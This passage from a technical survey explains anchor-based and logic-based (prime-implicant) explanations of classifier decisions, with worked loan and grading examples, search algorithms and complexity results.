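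Later authors have made limited use of this work. *xpSHACL* (2025), a paper on explaining why data fail a set of validation rules, mentions the 2023 framework as background on rule-based systems but doesn't develop its geometry.

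## A short rule that almost always holds

Mullins bases simplicity on the shape of a region, while Ribeiro and colleagues start from the person who reads the explanation. In their view, people understand a classifier only if they can predict its behavior on new inputs. A person may answer "I don't know" for some inputs, but should be right when confident. Ribeiro and colleagues call the share of confident predictions that are correct "human precision", and argue that people who are often confident but wrong can hardly claim to understand the classifier.

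An explanation should therefore make clear when it applies, and it should be right when it does. LIME's weights may not make clear when they apply. In the review "This movie is not bad", they give "not" a positive influence, and a reader who assumes the same about a review containing "not good" will be wrong. The anchor requires both "not" and "bad", so a reader can see that it doesn't cover the second review. In most of the paper's tests, people predicted more accurately with anchors than with LIME's weights.

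### The definition

Let f be the classifier, x the observation and A a rule, with A(z) = 1 when an input z meets all the rule's conditions. The perturbation distribution D produces altered versions of x, and D(z|A) is the same distribution restricted to inputs that meet the rule. Precision is measured under this restricted distribution:

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), with z drawn from D(z|A)

The rule is an anchor if the observation meets it and its precision is at least a threshold τ:

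A(x) = 1 and prec(A) ≥ τ

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95, so an anchor may be wrong for up to one altered input in twenty.

The method alters the observation differently for each kind of data. In a text, it replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. In a table, it keeps the features in the rule fixed and copies all the others together from another row, which preserves the relationships among the copied values. In an image, it pastes another picture over everything outside the rule, which the paper admits is quite unrealistic.

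Computing the precision exactly is not feasible for an arbitrary classifier and distribution. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore estimate it from samples and require only that the rule probably reaches the threshold:

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The threshold τ limits how many exceptions the rule may have, and δ limits the chance that sampling error lets through a rule with more exceptions than τ allows. In the paper's experiments, δ is 0.05.

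Among the rules that satisfy this condition, the aim is to find the one with the greatest coverage, which is also measured under D.

### Conditions that a person can check

The region is simple because a person can easily check the rule that describes it. The rule's conditions must make sense to people, even if the classifier uses something else. The film-review classifier, for instance, converts each sentence into a list of numbers that would mean nothing to a reader, but its anchors mention only words. The conditions are joined by "and", so the reader can check them one at a time without arithmetic.

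Shorter rules are easier to check, but the definition of an anchor doesn't limit the number of conditions. Rules are short when they are because the method prefers high coverage and starts its search with no conditions. An anchor may still be long for an observation close to a decision boundary.

A short rule can expose odd behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues asked a visual question-answering system what animal a picture showed, and it answered "dog". The anchor for this answer was the single word "What", and the system also answered "dog" when asked "What floor is featured in this picture?" about the same picture. A longer anchor, for a classifier that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again, has five conditions: the person is male, black and unmarried, has one to five prior offences, and committed a crime that was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that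 using this classifier for bail decisions would be unfair.

Anchors can also explain any yes-or-no property of a more complicated output, such as whether a translation contains a particular word. In Portuguese, the word for "this" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to. When a system translates "This is the question we must address", the words "This", "is" and "question" form an anchor for the feminine form "Esta". Explaining the whole output remains an open problem.

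### The loan applicant at 95% precision

For the loan applicant, with an income of 7 and a debt of 2, we can use other applicants drawn from the square as the altered inputs. Precision and coverage are then shares of area, as before.

A rule with only one condition is not precise enough. The rule "income at least a" has a precision of (6 + a)/20 for any a from 2 upwards, and "debt at most b" has a precision of 0.8 − b/20 for any b up to 8, so neither can exceed 80%, however strict the threshold. Even among people with almost no debt, the classifier refuses the one in five whose income is below 2. The strictest thresholds this applicant meets give 65% for income and 70% for debt.

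With both conditions, the region is a box of width 10 − a and height b. If it contains any refused applicants, they form a right-angled triangle in one corner, with two sides of length b + 2 − a. The precision is therefore

1 − (b + 2 − a)² / (2b(10 − a))

The size of the triangle depends only on the sum of the box's width and height. For a given sum, a square has the largest area, so the best box is a square. The rule "Income at least 5.25 and debt at most 4.75" gives a square of side 4.75 and area about 22.56, of which the refused triangle covers 1.125. Its precision is 95.0% and its coverage is 22.6%.

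The largest box without any refusals covers 16%, so allowing one exception in twenty increases coverage by about two-fifths. All the exceptions lie in the corner where income is below 6.75 and debt is above 3.25, and the classifier refuses half of the applicants there. An applicant with an income of 5.5 and a debt of 4.5 meets both conditions of the rule but is refused. The rule doesn't show that such applicants are more likely to be refused than the rest.

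### Building the rule one condition at a time

If there are d possible conditions, there are 2^d possible rules. A sentence of 30 different words has more than a billion, so trying them all is impractical. The simplest search that Ribeiro and colleagues describe starts from the empty rule, which applies to everything. At each step, it tries adding each remaining condition separately, keeps the version with the highest estimated precision, and stops when that version qualifies as an anchor.

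Estimating precision takes the most computation, because each sample requires a run of the classifier. Sampling clearly poor candidates as often as promising ones would be wasteful, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is an arm. Pulling it means drawing an altered input that meets the rule and running the classifier on it. The reward is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes, so the average reward is the rule's precision. The aim is to find the best arm with as few pulls as possible.

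They use an existing algorithm for this, KL-LUCB, which maintains a range of plausible values for each candidate's precision. The range depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two possible precisions p and q, it is

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If a share p of n samples kept the label, the plausible values of the true share are those q for which n × KL(p, q) is below a certain limit. More samples therefore narrow the range.

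In each round, KL-LUCB draws one sample for the leader, the candidate with the highest average so far, and another for the rival with the highest upper limit. It stops when the rival's upper limit is no more than a tolerance ε above the leader's lower limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the leader's true precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. Ribeiro and colleagues set ε to 0.1. In the loan example, a search could therefore choose "income at least 7", with 65% precision, over "debt at most 2", with 70%, and still meet this guarantee.

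Another weakness of adding conditions one at a time is that the search can't undo a poor choice. Suppose it starts with "debt at most 2", the most precise single condition that the applicant meets. The largest box it can then reach at 95% precision is "income at least 2.8 and debt at most 2", which covers only 14.4% of applicants. To reach 22.6%, the search would have to relax the debt limit, but it can only add conditions.

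Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps the best B rules at each step instead of one. With B set to 10, it extends all ten rules, keeps the ten most promising results, and records the qualifying rule with the greatest coverage. It discards any rule that covers no more than the recorded one, because further conditions can't increase coverage. When no candidates remain, it returns the recorded rule.

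The beam makes a poor result less likely but doesn't rule it out, because it ranks candidates by precision. "Debt at most 4.75" has a precision of only 56% on its own. If the thresholds could vary in steps of 0.25, more than ten stricter conditions would have higher precision and could push both it and "income at least 5.25" out of the beam. The search might then never consider the best box, which combines those two conditions.

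### What the search guarantees

The final rule has a precision of at least 95% under the perturbation distribution, with high confidence, though how high depends on the settings. The experiments in *MAnchors* used a δ of 0.6, which by that paper's definition requires only 40% confidence that the rule reaches the threshold. Because rules may have exceptions, two anchors for different labels can apply to the same input.

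The search isn't guaranteed to find the rule with the greatest coverage or the fewest conditions. At each step, its precision guarantee applies only to the candidates it compares, and it may already have discarded those that would have led to a better rule.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a rule matching the observation exactly always qualifies, so the search always has a rule to return and must end after a limited number of steps. Such a rule is the empty explanation again, and they acknowledge that it is of little use.

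Even this fallback can fail when a program divides numerical features into coarse intervals. According to its documentation, Alibi, a software library that includes the method, divides each feature at its quantiles, such as the quarter points, and fixes the interval containing the observation. For the loan applicant, these intervals are 5 to 7.5 for income and 0 to 2.5 for debt. Together they give a precision of 100% but a coverage of only 6.25%, partly because the rule now has an unnecessary upper limit on income.

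The classifier also approves an applicant with an income of 7 and a debt of 3, but no rule for this applicant reaches 95% precision. The debt falls in the interval from 2.5 to 5, and even the most specific rule available, which fixes both intervals, has a precision of only 68%. In such cases, Alibi still returns the best rule it can find. It may also return the empty rule when almost every altered input keeps the label. According to the documentation, this can happen with very imbalanced data, in which one label is far more common than the others.

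The number of samples needed depends on how close a rule's precision is to the threshold. A perfect rule can pass a simple test after 59 samples, because a rule with precision below 95% would have less than a 5% chance of matching the label 59 times in a row. The best loan rule has a precision of about 95.01%. Distinguishing it from a rule at exactly 95% with similar confidence would take more than ten million samples, so in practice one would accept a slightly smaller box. Ribeiro and colleagues note that close comparisons between candidates can require very many samples, and suggest loosening the tolerance or capping the number of samples. Their explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes each.

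### Which words the method selects

The guarantees concern precision, but a rule can be precise without containing the words that the classifier relies on. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) examined this by applying anchors to text classifiers simple enough that the relevant words are already known. For their proofs, they replaced the beam search with an exhaustive one. It considers every set of words in the text, keeps those with at least 95% precision, and selects the shortest. It breaks ties in length by choosing the most precise set, and any remaining ties at random.

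Their altered texts also follow the official program rather than the 2018 paper. Each word outside the candidate anchor has a probability of one half of being replaced by a placeholder for an unknown word. The classifiers represent a text by TF-IDF, which multiplies each word's count in the text by a measure of its rarity in the whole collection. The placeholder doesn't occur in the collection, so inserting it has the same effect as deleting the word.

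Lopardo and colleagues first prove that a word the classifier ignores never appears in an anchor from the exhaustive search, because leaving the word out makes the anchor shorter without changing its precision.

They then consider a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is the presence of these two words, as one would hope. But suppose a review contains "very" five times and "good" once. If the anchor contains only "good", an altered review loses the positive label only when all five occurrences of "very" disappear. This happens with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, so "good" alone has a precision of about 97%. With four occurrences the probability is 6.25%, which is too high, so the anchor needs both words.

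In 100 runs on each of two reviews, the official program's results mostly matched the proof. "Very" appeared in the anchor when the review contained it four times, but usually not when the review contained it five times. The classifier's label depends on the word just as much in both cases. A reader who trusted the shorter anchor would wrongly expect a positive label for "The food is good". That anchor has 97% precision only among altered copies of a review that repeats "very" five times.

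### Linear text classifiers

For linear classifiers the result is more reassuring. Such a classifier adds up a score and gives the positive label if the score is above zero. Write λ₀ for the constant term, λⱼ for the weight of word j, vⱼ for its rarity and Mⱼ for the number of times it remains in an altered text:

score = λ₀ + Σ λⱼ vⱼ Mⱼ

If the text contains word j mⱼ times and the anchor fixes aⱼ of these occurrences, each of the others remains with a probability of one half. The average of Mⱼ is then (mⱼ + aⱼ)/2 and its variance is (mⱼ − aⱼ)/4. In a text with many different words, the score approximately follows a normal distribution, so

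precision ≈ Φ(average score / standard deviation of the score)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Fixing one more occurrence of a word raises the average score by λⱼvⱼ/2 and removes some of the variation.

Lopardo and colleagues prove that, if we use this approximation for precision and the constant term is not too negative, the exhaustive search selects words in order of λⱼvⱼ. It takes every occurrence of the first word before moving on to the second, never includes words that count against the label, and stops when the anchor reaches the precision threshold.

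Because of the factor vⱼ, a rare word can come before one with a larger weight. In a collection of 1,000 reviews, a word found in only one has a rarity of about 7.2, and a word found in 100 has a rarity of about 3.3. The rare word would therefore come first even if the common one had twice the weight.

The proof's weak point is the normal approximation. The proven limit on its error is at least 7.15 divided by the square root of the number of different words. For a text with 100 different words this is about 0.7, which is so large that it puts almost no constraint on a probability. In simulations, though, Lopardo and colleagues found the approximation far more accurate than this limit guarantees, even for short texts.

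They tested the predicted order on reviews of restaurants, businesses on Yelp, and films on IMDB. They ran the official program ten times on each positively classified review and compared the anchor with the same number of words from the top of the predicted list. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no words in common.

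They also tried neural networks. Near any one text, a network behaves roughly like a linear classifier, so they replaced each weight λⱼ with the network's partial derivative, which measures how quickly its score changes with that word's value. The table gives the average similarity for all reviews and, after the slash, for reviews whose predicted probability of being positive was below 0.75.

| Classifier | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
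|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (linear) | 0.69 / 0.82 | 0.35 / 0.80 | 0.32 / 0.59 |
| Network, 3 layers | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.82 | 0.45 / 0.68 |
| Network, 10 layers | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.81 |
| Network, 20 layers | 0.73 / none | 0.60 / none | 0.63 / 0.74 |

The agreement is good for uncertain predictions and often poor otherwise. Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to the fact that many short anchors reach 95% when a prediction is confident, and the official program picks among them at random. An anchor for an easy review may therefore be one of many equally good ones. The link to derivatives remains a conjecture for the networks, although the results support it. If it holds, anyone with access to a network's derivatives could find the likely anchor words without a search.

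### The official program and the ideal

Several of these results depend on how the official program, as of February 2023, differs from the method in the 2018 paper. The program inserts the placeholder by default and has no option to choose similar words the way the paper describes. It can instead use a language model to suggest replacements, and Lopardo and colleagues found that their results still held when it did.

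For text, the program also looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the greatest coverage, because calculating coverage can be slow and requires a collection of texts that may not be available. Shorter anchors tend to have greater coverage, but anchors of the same length can differ greatly in coverage. For example, the program doesn't distinguish between a pair of common words that might occur together in a tenth of all reviews and a pair of rare words that might occur together in hardly any.

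Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau note in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), a short companion paper, that the program is not designed to return the best anchor. In their tests, it matched the exhaustive search exactly for simple rule-based classifiers and decision trees. For three other kinds of classifier, the similarity between the two was 0.87 to 0.93 on restaurant reviews, which average 11 words, and 0.68 to 0.75 on Yelp reviews, which average 133. The program also sometimes selected words that the classifier ignores, such as "indie", which appeared in four anchors in one example. Lopardo and colleagues suspect that the approximate search is responsible, because the exhaustive search provably never selects such words.

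### Faster searches and other kinds of condition

Much of the later work tries to make the search run the classifier fewer times, which matters most when the classifier is a large language model. In *MAnchors*, the original search took an average of 513 seconds to explain one review label from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The new method reduced this to 59 seconds by reusing unfinished rules from earlier explanations.

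Suppose the stored rule for "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" is the word "best". For a new review that calls somebody "really nice", the method substitutes the word closest in meaning, "nice", and then adds conditions until the rule reaches the required precision. Starting from a poorer rule makes the final anchors slightly worse. For Llama 3, the average anchor grew from 4.3 words to 5.4, and coverage fell from 10% to 9%. With fast classifiers, the method was only about twice as fast as the original.

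*ReasonX* (2026) replaces the search with rules read off a decision tree that imitates the classifier. On 100 test inputs, its rules had higher average precision and coverage than anchors, but the anchors were shorter. The comparison is slightly uneven because the original method always returned a rule, whereas *ReasonX* returned none when its tree's confidence was too low. Requiring higher confidence made anchors longer and less general. It appeared to make the rules from *ReasonX* more general, but the paper suggests that this was because fewer inputs received a rule.

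*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2024) keeps the search but replaces individual words in the conditions with concepts, such as a topic in a text or an object in a picture. A large model generates altered texts or pictures that have some of the observation's concepts and lack others. For film reviews labelled by the language model DeepSeek-V3, coverage rose from 4.7% to 23.5%. Across all tests, precision rose by an average of 13 percentage points.

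Concepts make the region broader but its boundary less clear. Anyone can check whether a review contains the word "bad", but two readers may disagree about whether it criticises the acting. The altered inputs also don't always have the requested concepts. Liu and colleagues found that 96.8% did, and the error of about 3% is not much smaller than the 5% of exceptions that an anchor may have.

*WASD* (2026) instead states conditions about neurons inside a language model. It ranks the neurons by how much they contribute to an output and goes through the list once, keeping each one that raises precision when held at a particular value. This takes fewer comparisons than trying every extension at each step. Once the rule reaches the threshold, the method removes any unnecessary neurons, including early choices that later became redundant. But a user can't tell from a new prompt whether it meets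 the conditions, so the rule no longer does what Ribeiro and colleagues wanted an anchor to do for its reader.

*RUBEN* (2026) explains the answers of language models that receive retrieved documents along with a question. Each condition in a rule is the presence of one document, which is easy to check. The user supplies a test for the answer, such as whether it is malicious. A rule might be that the model always gives a malicious answer if the prompt contains the second and fifth of five documents. *RUBEN* looks for minimal rules, in which no smaller set of the same documents would be enough. With five documents there are only 32 sets to check. The result is supposed to follow every time, with no 5% allowance for exceptions, although randomness in the model can change the rules from one run to the next.

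## A minimal condition that never fails

The best 95% rule for the loan applicant also covers someone with an income of 5.5 and a debt of 4.5, whom the classifier refuses. If that person complained, the bank could reply that the rule allows one exception in twenty, so no single refusal can refute it. The rule isn't sufficient for approval in the ordinary sense, because a sufficient condition has no exceptions.

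Researchers who take a logic-based approach therefore accept a condition only if every possible input that meets it gets the same label. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, prove that two decisions with a reason in common must be the same, whereas two anchors with exceptions can apply to one input and point to different labels. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, consider it a particular concern in safety-critical settings when an explanation also fits inputs with another label. A strict guarantee also removes the need to decide how many exceptions to allow and how to sample the altered inputs.

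A guarantee alone would allow all the trivial regions, so the condition must also be simple. Here, a condition is simple if every part of it is needed. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) looks for a minimal set of the observation's feature values that keeps the label the same whatever values the other features take. The paper describes an anchor as a probabilistic extension of this idea, because an anchor only makes a change of label unlikely.

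### Prime implicants in a small example

The idea comes from Boolean logic, where every feature is either true or false. Darwiche and Hirth use a classifier with three such features, X, Y and Z. It gives the positive label when Z is true and X and Y have the same value. Suppose a bank asks mortgage applicants whether they already own a home. X is the applicant's answer, Y is the entry in the land register, and Z is whether the applicant passed an identity check. The classifier approves everyone who passed the check and whose answer matches the register.

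An implicant of a label is a conjunction of feature values that guarantees the label. For example, "answer yes, register no, check failed" is an implicant of refusal. It is longer than necessary, because "check failed" guarantees refusal by itself. A prime implicant is an implicant that loses its guarantee if we remove any part of it. Refusal has three prime implicants: "check failed", "answer yes, register no" and "answer no, register yes". Approval has two, and each includes all three features.

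To explain a particular decision, we take the prime implicants of its label that are true of the observation. The table lists them for all eight possible applicants.

| Answer | Register | Check | Decision | Minimal sufficient conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | passed | approve | all three values |
| no | no | passed | approve | all three values |
| yes | no | passed | refuse | answer yes, register no |
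| no | yes | passed | refuse | answer no, register yes |
| yes | yes | failed | refuse | check failed |
| no | no | failed | refuse | check failed |
| yes | no | failed | refuse | check failed; or answer yes, register no |
| no | yes | failed | refuse | check failed; or answer no, register yes |

The last two applicants each have two explanations of different lengths. Both are subset-minimal, meaning that dropping any value from either would lose the guarantee. Only "check failed" is also the smallest, because it uses the fewest features.

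For the approved applicants, the minimal condition is the whole input. If only a home owner's answer or only their register entry changed, the classifier would refuse the application. If both changed, it would still approve the application, but for a different reason, as Darwiche and Hirth point out.

### The general definition

Let f be the classifier, x the observation and S a set of features. S is an abductive explanation of the label if

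f(z) = f(x) for every input z that has the same values as x for the features in S

and no smaller set contained in S has this property. Shih and colleagues call this a PI-explanation, short for prime implicant, and Darwiche and Hirth call it a sufficient reason. Its region consists of all the inputs that share those values with the observation.

Every observation has at least one abductive explanation, since we can start with all the features and drop superfluous ones until every remaining feature is needed. It may also have many. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 yes-or-no votes. For one Republican they found 30 abductive explanations, and even the two shortest list nine votes each. Although these two explanations are minimal, each would cover only one voting record in 512 if every combination of votes were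 equally likely.

Darwiche and Hirth suggest joining all the abductive explanations of a decision with "or", and call the result the decision's complete reason. In their example, a college admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and meet at least one of three other conditions: a high grade average, work experience or a previous application. Greg passed the exam, has worked and has applied before, but his grades are low. His complete reason is that he passed the exam and has either worked or applied before. Susan is a first-time applicant without work experience, and the college admits her because she passed the exam and has high grades. A complete reason avoids an arbitrary choice among explanations, but it would be hard to read with 30 explanations.

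### Freeing one feature at a time

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, describe a simple deletion algorithm for finding one abductive explanation. It starts with every feature fixed at the observation's value, then frees the features one at a time. After freeing each feature, it uses a solver, a program that searches for solutions to a set of constraints, to look for an input that has all the remaining fixed values but a different label. If such an input exists, the algorithm fixes the feature again; otherwise, the feature stays free.

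For the mortgage applicant who answered yes, has no entry in the register and failed the identity check, the result depends on which feature the algorithm frees first. If it starts with the answer, it can free both the answer and the register entry, because the failed check still guarantees refusal. It must keep the check, because with nothing fixed, some inputs would lead to approval. The result is "check failed". If it frees the check first, it must keep both the answer and the register entry, because only their disagreement then guarantees refusal. The result is "answer yes, register no".

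The algorithm needs only one pass through the features. Freeing a feature can only add inputs to the region, so an input that prevented the algorithm from freeing a feature earlier would still prevent it later. With 20 features, the algorithm therefore needs 20 searches.

To use a solver, one must first translate the classifier into constraints. Ignatiev and colleagues do this for neural networks whose neurons each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Let a be the sum, y the output, s a spare variable and w a switch that is either 0 or 1. The constraints for one neuron are

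a = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

y ≤ 0 if w = 1, and s ≤ 0 if w = 0

At least one of y and s is therefore 0. If the sum is 3, y is 3 and s is 0, and if it is −3, y is 0 and s is 3. The full set of constraints links all the neurons, fixes the chosen features and requires a different label. Any solution is a counterexample to the proposed explanation, and if there is no solution, the explanation is correct.

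*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes a similar translation for boosted trees, a type of classifier that adds up numbers from many decision trees. Each path through a tree gives the constraint that if the input passes the tests on the path, the tree outputs the number at the end. The resulting guarantee covers only the label, not the classifier's confidence, which might be near 100% for the observation and barely high enough to give the same label elsewhere in the region.

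The order in which the algorithm frees the features can greatly affect how sensible the explanation looks. Ignatiev and colleagues explained how a network tells apart pictures of two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3. When they freed the pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the algorithm freed the top of the picture and kept the bottom. They call the result logically correct but accept that it may not satisfy some users, because it gives no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. They suggest freeing the pixels farthest from the centre first. People still have to judge which order gives a useful explanation, because the logic guarantees only that the explanation is correct.

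### Finding the smallest explanation

Ignatiev and colleagues use a different algorithm to find the smallest explanation. It picks a set of features and uses the solver to search for a counterexample. Any counterexample differs from the observation in some features, and a correct explanation has to fix at least one of them. The algorithm records those features as a group, picks the smallest set that includes at least one feature from every recorded group, and repeats the search until the solver finds no counterexample.

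For the same refused applicant, the algorithm first tries fixing nothing. The solver might return an approved home owner, who differs from the refused applicant in the register entry and the check. Suppose the algorithm next tries fixing the register entry. The solver then finds an approved applicant who answered no and so differs in the answer, as well as in the check. Only the check appears in both sets of differences, so the algorithm tries fixing that alone, and no counterexample remains.

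The two groups in this example, {register, check} and {answer, check}, are contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that could change the label if they were free to vary. According to Izza and Marques-Silva, each abductive explanation is a minimal set that includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. The only minimal sets that include a feature from each group here are {check} and {answer, register}, which are the applicant's two abductive explanations.

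### Computational complexity

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard these searches are for classifiers with Boolean features. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. All known methods for NP-complete and coNP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, and most experts believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still.

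| Classifier | Does fixing these features guarantee the label? | Would some set of at most k features guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams, including trees | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Linear classifiers | polynomial | polynomial |
| Neural networks | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

To check an explanation for a decision tree, one can see whether the fixed values rule out every leaf with a different label. For a linear classifier, one can give every free feature its least favourable value and see whether the label changes. For instance, if the loan applicant's income is fixed at 7, the least favourable debt is 10, and the difference of −3 is below the required 2. This shortcut doesn't work for a neural network, because the least favourable value of one feature may depend on the values of the others.

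The deletion algorithm makes only one check per feature, so it is easy whenever checking is easy. A subset-minimal explanation for a decision tree is therefore easy to find, but the smallest one is hard to find, a contrast that *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) emphasises. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that even approximating the smallest size is hard if a certain share of exceptions is allowed. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) also found that producing even one shortest explanation is hard for a broad class of classifiers, although their algorithm appeared quite efficient in tests.

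Barceló and colleagues use complexity to compare how interpretable different classifiers are. By this standard, linear classifiers and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks, but neither is always more interpretable than the other. They don't claim that complexity is the right notion of interpretability. A computer might quickly find a condition with 500 parts that no person could make sense of.

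A random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees, is harder to explain than a single tree. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that even deciding whether a given set of features is an abductive explanation of a forest's label is Dᵖ-complete. Problems in the class Dᵖ combine an NP problem with a coNP problem. In this case, one must check both that fixing the values of these features guarantees the label and that freeing any one of them would lose the guarantee.

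Their proof turns any logical formula made of n conjunctions joined by "or" into a forest. The forest has one tree for each conjunction, which votes yes exactly when that conjunction is true, and n − 1 trees that always vote yes. If at least one conjunction is true, there are at least n yes votes out of 2n − 1, so yes wins. If none is true, there are only n − 1 yes votes, so yes loses. The forest therefore gives the same answer as the formula. A fast way to recognise the forest's abductive explanations would then also recognise the formula's prime implicants, a problem already known to be Dᵖ-complete.

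### How far exact methods scale

Typical cases can be much easier than the worst case. Ignatiev and colleagues tested small neural networks, with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, on datasets with 9 to 32 features. Their better solver usually found a subset-minimal explanation in under a second. The explanations included about 60% of the features on average, and all of them for some observations.

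The smallest explanations took much longer to find than subset-minimal ones. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, subset-minimal explanations averaged 11.4 features and took 0.06 seconds, while the smallest averaged 9.4 features and took almost 3 seconds. For three other datasets, the program couldn't find the smallest explanation for every observation within half an hour. Ignatiev and colleagues doubt that the smaller size is worth the extra time. For the handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, a subset-minimal explanation took an average of 53 seconds and contained about 500 of them. The program found no smallest explanation within an hour.

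Ignatiev and colleagues also trained four neural networks on the congressional votes and explained the label of the same Republican. These explanations used three to five votes, compared with nine for the classifier that Shih and colleagues used. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that this may be because neural networks generalise better. The explanations describe different classifiers, so the shorter ones aren't evidence of a better method.

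Random forests have proved easier to explain in practice than the theory might suggest. Izza and Marques-Silva translated them into logical formulas and usually found an explanation in a fraction of a second. On average, this was more than ten times faster than Ribeiro and colleagues' anchor search. But the exact method requires the complete structure of every tree, while the anchor search only requires running the classifier.

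Larger classifiers are still a problem. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) attributes the slow progress with neural networks to the many solver searches that each explanation requires. Its method begins with a much smaller network, built so that any explanation sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. The method then refines the small network step by step until the explanation is minimal. A user can stop early with an explanation that is correct but longer than necessary. In the paper's experiments, the method was substantially faster than earlier ones.

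*Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, by Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, uses a type of solver that satisfies as many constraints as possible to explain tree ensembles, which are classifiers that combine many trees. *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports that methods with solvers of this kind often fail to scale as the number and depth of the trees grow, and turns instead to classifiers made of rules, which have a simpler structure. That may be sensible for a bank choosing a new classifier, but it doesn't help explain the decisions of a large forest already in use.

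The guarantee also depends on translating the forest correctly for the solver. If the solver's version breaks tied votes differently from the real forest, the solver will prove something about the wrong classifier. Such mistakes do happen, and in 2025 Huang, Izza and colleagues reported bugs in PyXAI, a program for logic-based explanations. A page from CRIL, a computer science laboratory at the University of Artois, lists test files for their examples, one of which concerns a tie-breaking rule.

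### The exact values of the loan applicant

The loan applicant has an income of 7 and a debt of 2. Fixing the income at 7 doesn't guarantee approval, because the classifier refuses anyone with that income and a debt above 5. Fixing the debt at 2 doesn't guarantee it either, because the classifier refuses anyone with that debt and an income below 4. The only abductive explanation therefore fixes both features, and its region is a single point with a coverage of 0. The deletion algorithm returns the empty explanation it started with, "income 7 and debt 2".

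This happens to most applicants. For the 64% with an income of at least 2 and a debt of at most 8, who include everyone who is approved, the only abductive explanation is the complete input. The classifier refuses the other 36% because of one feature alone. For example, an applicant with an income of 1 is refused whatever their debt, so "income 1" is enough to explain the refusal. This tells the applicant that paying off debts wouldn't help. But the region is a line of people with an income of exactly 1, so its coverage is also 0, and the explanation doesn't show whether an income of 1.1 would have been enough.

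Minimality alone therefore doesn't avoid the triviality argument when features are continuous. It limits how many features a condition restricts, but not how narrowly it restricts them. Freeing a Boolean feature doubles the number of inputs in the region. But if even one continuous feature stays fixed at an exact value, the coverage is 0 whenever the inputs have a density, however many other features are free.

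### Intervals instead of exact values

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* addresses this weakness by replacing exact values with sets of values. It points out that giving a patient's height as between 1.75 and 1.84 metres is more insightful than giving it as exactly 1.825. The method widens one feature of an abductive explanation at a time and checks each step with a solver.

One of its examples is a classifier that grades students. The final score is the larger of two numbers, the mark for an optional project and a weighted sum of three other marks:

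score = max(0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, project)

All marks are between 0 and 10. The score is the larger of the project mark and a weighted sum of the other three marks, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student has 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 in the project, so the weighted sum and the project mark are both 8 and the grade is a B. The deletion algorithm keeps the quiz and project marks. The project mark of 8 prevents the score from falling below 8, and with a quiz mark of 5, the weighted sum can't exceed 8.5 even if the exam and homework marks are perfect.

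Widening the quiz mark in steps of 0.2 gives a range from 0 to 6.6, because 6.8 would allow a weighted sum of 9.04 and therefore an A. The project mark can range from 7 to 8.8. The explanation changes from "quiz 5 and project 8" to "quiz at most 6.6 and project between 7 and 8.8", which applies to many more students. The explanation needs the upper limits because an A is also a different label, though they may seem odd as part of a reason for a good grade.

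For features without a natural order, the method widens a condition by adding individual values. Another classifier in the paper predicts accident risk from a driver's age group and the colour of the car. For a young adult with a red car, the abductive explanation fixes both features, so it covers only one of the 18 possible combinations. The widened explanation is that the driver is a young adult or a senior and the car is red, blue, green or black. It covers all eight combinations that the classifier labels risky, which is possible because the label region has the permitted form. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) develops a related idea, "general" sufficient reasons, which are weaker conditions that identify more of the irrelevant aspects of an observation.

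Widening is feasible for forests of a realistic size. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* tested it on 38 datasets with forests of 100 trees, and it took an average of about 7 seconds per explanation overall and 144 seconds on the slowest dataset. Trees make the task easier because they compare each feature with a limited number of thresholds, and values between two neighbouring thresholds always have the same effect. Each interval in an explanation of a tree or forest can therefore have a positive width. The rules may still be long. On a dataset of sonar signals with 60 features, the explanations restricted about 36 features on average, and widening the permitted values doesn't remove any features from the rule.

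### The largest box without exceptions

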